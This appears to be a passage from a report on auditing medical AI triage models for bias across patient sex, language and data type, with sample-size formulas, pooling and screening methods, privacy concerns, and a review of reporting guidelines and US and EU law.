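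FAME bases the disparity scores on the error rates of small classifiers, one attached to each data type, but it never trains these classifiers. Their errors are therefore a poor guide to whether doctors' notes, for example, are fairer than laboratory values.

The table gives the disparity of the final predictions, where lower is better.

| Method | Death in intensive care | Long stay | Mechanical ventilation |
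|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.39% | 0.34% | 3.11% |
| Fairness weights without feature scaling | 1.66% | 0.07% | 4.96% |
| Full FAME | 0.44% | 0.02% | 2.77% |
| No demographic details in the input | 0.79% | 0.55% | 1.29% |

For predicting death, the full FAME system had the lowest disparity and the highest AUC, 0.94. For predicting ventilation, leaving out demographic details gave less than half of FAME's disparity but lowered the AUC from 0.84 to 0.78. However, on another fairness measure, based on equalized odds, FAME did best for ventilation too.

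FAME's AUC of 1.00 for predicting long stays from only the first 24 hours of data is hard to believe. The best model in Yu and colleagues' benchmark reached 0.853 on a similar task. Information about the rest of the stay probably leaked into FAME's input. When a model makes almost no errors, its error rates can't differ much between groups, so the near-zero disparity isn't evidence of fairness.

On the other two tasks, the fairness weights without feature scaling produced more disparity than equal weights. Hooman and colleagues credit the weighting with much of FAME's improvement, but in these results the weighting helps only when combined with feature scaling. A hospital could start more simply by training one model with demographic details and one without, then comparing their miss rates in each group of its own patients.

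## How to test patient group, language and data type together

Suppose an urgent care clinic in Houston wants to use a vision-language model for patients with a cough. Patients write in English or Spanish, and some also have a chest X-ray. The model decides whether each patient should see a doctor today or can manage at home. The clinic wants to know whether the model does worse for women than for men, and whether any gap depends on the language or on whether an X-ray is attached.

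The clinic should first decide which error matters most. Here it is advising someone with pneumonia to stay at home, so the main measure is the miss rate, the share of patients with pneumonia who get that advice. The clinic should also count unnecessary visits, because a model that recommended a visit for everyone would have a miss rate of zero. To determine which patients had pneumonia, radiologists could reread the X-rays and check what happened to each patient later, since the original doctors may have missed some cases.

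Sex is a practical attribute to test first because the clinic sees many men and women in both languages. Race is harder to separate from language in Houston, where most Spanish-speaking patients are probably Hispanic. A tester can make up a Spanish message from a Black patient but would still need a real X-ray from such a patient to go with it.

### Building the cases

The clinic could collect real messages in both languages, translate each message into the other language, and have experts review the translations. Starting only from English messages might give English an advantage. Every prompt should include the patient's location, Houston, so that the model doesn't infer the patient's country from the language.

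The cue for sex should be equally clear in both languages. *Estoy muy cansada* ("I'm very tired") shows that the writer is a woman, while the English sentence doesn't. Stating the patient's sex in both versions solves this, as long as the Spanish word endings match it. The cues should also be similar in length. Bellibatlu and colleagues had to correct an early design in which the label for limited English changed the form of the text as well as its meaning.

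The set should include plenty of unclear cases, which automatic filtering can easily remove. For *PAINT*, Zhang and colleagues kept only cases on which three models agreed, which excluded 7% to 11% of the exam questions and nearly a third of the Brazilian hospital records. The excluded exam questions were harder for GPT-5, which had a macro-F1 of 0.63 to 0.73 at telling whether the patient had pain, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 on the rest.

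The clinic can then give the model three versions of each patient's information:

- the message alone
- the message with a radiologist's written findings
- the message with the X-ray itself

The written findings can stay in English, as they would in a Houston record, so that only the language of the message changes. The tester can switch the patient's sex in the two text versions. In the X-ray version, the stated sex has to match the real patient's, because a switched label would contradict the image, and altering the image to match the label might change the signs of disease. Comparing the X-ray version with the message-only version also shows whether the model uses the X-ray at all.

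### Running and grading the test

The clinic should test the same model version and settings that it will use with patients, and rerun some prompts unchanged to measure how much the answers vary by chance. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running the versions of each case in random order and recording the time of each run, since a company can update a model without changing its name. They also suggest adding an irrelevant detail to some cases to see how much any change in wording affects the answers.

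Their pilot shows why these controls are useful. Changing the patient's description altered at most six of 24 decisions, but repeating the original description altered five, so the changes may not indicate bias. The comparison was also flawed because, after one set of prompts was declined, the researchers reissued them with a note that the cases were synthetic, and the prompts no longer matched. A refusal should count as a result, and any retry should use exactly the same text.

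A program can score the decision, but clinicians need to grade any written advice. At least two clinicians fluent in each language should grade independently, and they should grade some of the same answers so that the clinic can measure their agreement. Bilingual clinicians should also grade some answers in both languages, to check whether the graders in one language are harsher.

A harsh grader distorts the difference in gaps less than the language gap. If the Spanish graders take half a point off every answer, Spanish looks worse than English, but the gap between women and men in Spanish stays the same. A poor translation that harms both versions of a case equally also leaves that gap unchanged. Graders who are harsher only on the answers for women would still distort the result.

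### Estimating the difference in gaps

Write *m* for the miss rate in each of the four cells, meaning the four combinations of sex and language. The difference in gaps is

D = (*m* women, Spanish − *m* men, Spanish) − (*m* women, English − *m* men, English).

If the model misses 36% of women and 28% of men in Spanish, and 31% and 29% in English, D is 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points. When every cell contains different patients, the variance of D is the sum of four terms,

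Var(D) = Σ *m*(1 − *m*) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of patients with pneumonia in the cell. With 500 in each, the standard error is 4.1 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 14. After testing 2,000 patients, the clinic still couldn't tell whether Spanish made the gap worse.

The number of patients needed in each cell is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *k* × *m*(1 − *m*) / δ²,

where *k* is the number of cells in the comparison and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. If the model gets 70% of cases right, detecting a five-point gap between two groups takes about 1,300 patients in each. Detecting a five-point difference in gaps takes about 2,600 in each of four cells. The total rises from 2,600 to 10,500 because there are twice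 as many cells and each needs twice as many patients.

Testing whether the difference in gaps is larger with X-rays than with text requires eight cells of about 5,300 patients each, or about 42,000 in total. A clinic can usually skip this test, because it needs to know whether the model is safe with the data it will receive, not how much the data types differ.

These numbers include only patients with pneumonia. If one in ten coughing patients has it, the clinic would need about 26,000 coughing patients to get 2,600 cases. It can pick known pneumonia cases from its records to measure the miss rate, but it can't use those cases alone to estimate how often a warning is correct.

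The clinic should also decide in advance whether to compare gaps in percentage points or as ratios. Suppose the miss rates for two patient groups are 10% and 20% in English, and 20% and 40% in Spanish. The gap grows from 10 to 20 percentage points, but the second group's miss rate is twice the first's in both languages. Publishing all four rates lets readers make either comparison.

### Using the same case more than once

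For text, the same case can appear in all four cells, as a woman and a man in English and in Spanish. Cases that are easy or hard in every version then cancel out. The number of cases needed falls to about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*f* English + *f* Spanish) / δ²,

where *f* is the share of cases in which the model is right for one sex and wrong for the other. If *f* is 8% in English and 12% in Spanish, about 630 cases are enough to detect a five-point difference in gaps. If it is 40% in both languages, the clinic needs about 2,500. The formula assumes that the model's changes in one language are unrelated to its changes in the other. If the same cases tend to favour the same sex in both, fewer cases will do.

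A pilot can estimate *f*, but an estimate from very few cases may be misleading. Bellibatlu and colleagues' estimate of their noise floor fell from 13.6% with four cases to 8.7% with 16. This raised the number of cases they would need from 184 to 289 to expect 25 changed decisions.

Running each version several times and averaging the results reduces the part of *f* that comes from noise. This is useful when translations and clinicians cost more than model calls. A majority vote is less useful. Voting over five runs removed only 39% of the noise on Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model (95% confidence interval 18% to 64%). Voting also changes the system being tested, which may then differ from the one the clinic uses.

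A tester can pair the same X-ray with an English message and its Spanish translation, but can't use the same patient as both a woman and a man. The tester therefore measures how much each patient's result changes with the language, then compares the average change for women and men. If the language changes whether the model is right for 15% of patients in each group, about 940 women and 940 men with pneumonia are enough for this comparison.

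| What the clinic measures (five-point difference) | Patients or cases | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the sexes in one language, different patients | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Difference in gaps, different patients in all four cells | 10,500 | 10,500 |
| Difference in gaps, each text case in all four versions | 630 | 2,500 |
| Difference in gaps, each X-ray patient in both languages | 1,900 | 3,800 |

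Testing each X-ray with a message in two languages takes fewer patients than measuring the gap between the sexes in one language, because each patient serves as their own comparison. Differences in disease or X-ray quality therefore affect the result less, but they can still matter. If women in the sample have fainter signs of pneumonia, and the model relies more on the message when the signs are faint, poor Spanish will harm women more. Comparing women and men with equally visible disease would help to show whether the extra harm comes from sex or from the fainter signs.

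Translating each message also leaves out differences between the clinic's English-speaking and Spanish-speaking patients, such as how long they wait before seeking care. The clinic should therefore also report each group's miss rate on its original, untranslated messages.

### A full design has 216 cells

A test that combined *HealMed*'s nine languages, the English pain test's eight combinations of race and sex, and three data types would have 9 × 8 × 3 = 216 cells. With 2,600 different patients in each cell, it would need about 560,000 patients.

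Reusing cases makes this far more manageable. At the same rates of change as in the Houston example, 630 text cases and about 7,500 X-ray patients would be enough for each individual comparison. Each model would have to give about 158,000 answers, not much more than the 123,552 responses that Horiuchi and colleagues collected from three models. Having experts review 630 cases in eight languages besides English would also be less work than reviewing *HealMed*'s 1,000 cases. The hardest part would be finding 940 suitable X-rays for each of the eight groups.

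Such a test would also produce many false alarms. Comparing seven groups with white men and eight languages with English, in each of three data types, gives 168 differences in gaps. Chance alone would make about eight significant at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction would prevent most of these but require about two and a half times as many cases.

The simplest way to reduce the number of tests is to cover only the cells that the system will encounter in use. The Houston clinic has two languages, two sexes and perhaps two data types, which makes eight cells. But limiting the tests this way can exclude the people who need them most. If the clinic drops Vietnamese because few patients use it, it won't learn how well the tool works for those patients, who may start using it anyway. The clinic could offer the tool only in the languages it has tested.

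Another approach is to pool information across cells. A statistical model can combine a cell's own result with the average of similar cells,

pooled gap = *w* × own gap + (1 − *w*) × average gap,

where *w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²). Here τ is how much the true gaps vary between cells, and *s* is the standard error of the cell's own result. Suppose a small test finds a 12-point gap in Vietnamese with a standard error of six points, while the average gap across languages is four points and τ is three. Then *w* is 0.2 and the pooled gap is 5.6 points.

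The pooled figure is usually closer to the truth, but it can hide a language whose results really do differ. For example, pooling *HealMed*'s results for Thai and Zulu could badly understate the problem in Zulu. Pooling across patient attributes is even riskier because opposite changes can cancel out, as they did in the police dispatch experiment. A report that pools results should show each cell's result beside the pooled one.

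A tester can also screen many cells with a small sample and follow up on the largest gaps. With 100 text cases and the same rates of change as before, the standard error is about 4.5 points. Following up every difference above five points would miss about half of the true five-point differences and flag about a quarter of the comparisons with no true difference. It would miss far fewer 15-point differences. The follow-up needs new cases because chance inflates the largest gaps in a screen.

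A clinic about to use a tool would probably do best to test the combinations of patient group, language and data type it will encounter. Screening makes more sense for a developer that sells the same model in many countries.

### One clinic's test or a shared benchmark

A local test covers the clinic's actual model version, prompt, X-ray machine and patients. The clinic can keep the cases private, so they are unlikely to end up in training data, and it can repeat the test after each update.

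The test's main weakness is its small sample. If the Houston clinic can find 100 women and 100 men with pneumonia on X-ray, the standard error for the difference in gaps is about 5.5 points, so the margin of error is nearly 11 points. The test could detect a very large difference but not one of five points. Bellibatlu and colleagues also note that the hospitals that see the most patients who have limited English or are on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, are among the least able to pay for repeated testing.

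A large shared benchmark spreads the cost of translations and clinicians, can detect smaller performance gaps, and lets buyers compare models before choosing one. But developers can train on its public cases, and a model that does well on average may not do well with one hospital's scanner or the way its patients write.

A shared benchmark could cover the text cases, which are easy to copy and translate. Clinics that use the same software could each run the same X-ray test on their own patients and share only the counts. Ten clinics like the one in Houston would together have about 1,000 women and 1,000 men, enough to detect a five-point difference in gaps. The clinics could also compare their results, since a problem at one might not show up in the total.

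### Missing records and privacy

Many medical datasets don't record the attributes needed to test for bias. Queiroz and colleagues list a British collection of 26.5 million eye images that records age but not sex or race, and a 25-million-image collection from several countries that records none of the three. They attribute these gaps to legal, ethical and practical constraints, and warn that methods for improving fairness without this information have serious limitations.

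Testers can sometimes extract missing patient details, such as gender and ethnicity, from doctors' notes. Zhang and colleagues' models run on a single graphics processor, so a hospital can use them without sending records elsewhere. But their method classified gender only as male or female, and clinicians did not check the ethnicity labels.

Wrong group labels make a real gap between groups look smaller. If 10% of the patients in each of two groups belong to the other, a five-point gap shrinks to four points on average, and detecting it takes about 56% more patients. Missing labels can distort the result in either direction, especially if patients who distrust the hospital are less likely to state their ethnicity and also arrive sicker. Asking patients their ethnicity when they register, with the option to decline, is better than guessing it from a surname. The hospital should also report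 results for those who decline.

Dividing patients into small cells also makes them easier to identify. A report that the model missed pneumonia in one of two Somali-speaking women at a named clinic could reveal who she is. The clinic can withhold very small cells from public reports and still share them confidentially with a group that combines results from several sites. It shouldn't ignore the cells it withholds, and doctors could review the model's decisions for those two women one by one.

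### What guidelines and laws require

The main reporting guidelines don't require a crossed test. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Under the guideline, researchers should describe their data, including details such as languages and countries of origin, and explain how they handled missing data. They should also report settings such as temperature, the graders' qualifications and how well the graders agreed, and address fairness in the discussion. No item requires separate results for each language or patient group, so a study could follow the guideline and publish only one average for English and Spanish combined.

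STARD-AI is a similar guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, including those using images. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* that more than 240 people helped agree on its content. Its items cover the devices that captured the data, how researchers acquired and processed the data, and the intended sample size. Under the guideline, researchers report bias and fairness assessments only "if undertaken", and no item covers language.

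Researchers can therefore fill in the form without having tested for bias. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, from a study that analysed acoustic features, the rows for sample size and fairness assessments are blank. Both guidelines are meant to make studies transparent, so they can't be expected to set a minimum standard for safety. But a line for results by language and patient group would add little work for researchers.

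The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which take more than one type of data, recommends independent audits after a large-scale release, with published results broken down by type of user, such as by age, race or disability. The guidance isn't binding, and it sets no sample size or test design.

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias and consider the setting where people will use the systems. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, which would normally include X-ray software sold as a medical device, start on 2 August 2028.

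Developers also lack detailed technical standards. Under the Act, a system that meets official European standards is presumed to comply, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. A hospital buying a triage tool before the duties begin would benefit from asking the seller for miss rates by sex and language.

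In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. Its implementing rule, published in the eCFR, covers tools that support decisions about patient care. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained in a letter about AI that the rule doesn't require specific steps, so a crossed test would be one optional way to look for the risk.

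It's less clear how the duty to identify tools applies to a model that receives only an X-ray. The model has no input field for race or sex, although a classifier can infer both from the image. The general ban on discrimination still covers use of the model.

The legal importance of a measured gap has also changed. In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. Its Title VI rules had made hospitals liable for practices that harmed one group more, even unintentionally. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. The Section 1557 rule's text on decision tools remains in force, since a court struck down only the parts on gender identity, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). But enforcement is uncertain, and the American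 College of Radiology had already described the department's intentions as unclear in 2025, when hospitals had to start complying with the rule on tools.

The Section 1557 rule is more specific about translation. It requires a qualified human translator to review any machine translation a hospital uses for a text where accuracy is essential. That seems to cover a Houston clinic that translated the model's advice from English into Spanish. The rule doesn't mention models that generate advice directly in Spanish, even though the patient faces much the same risk.
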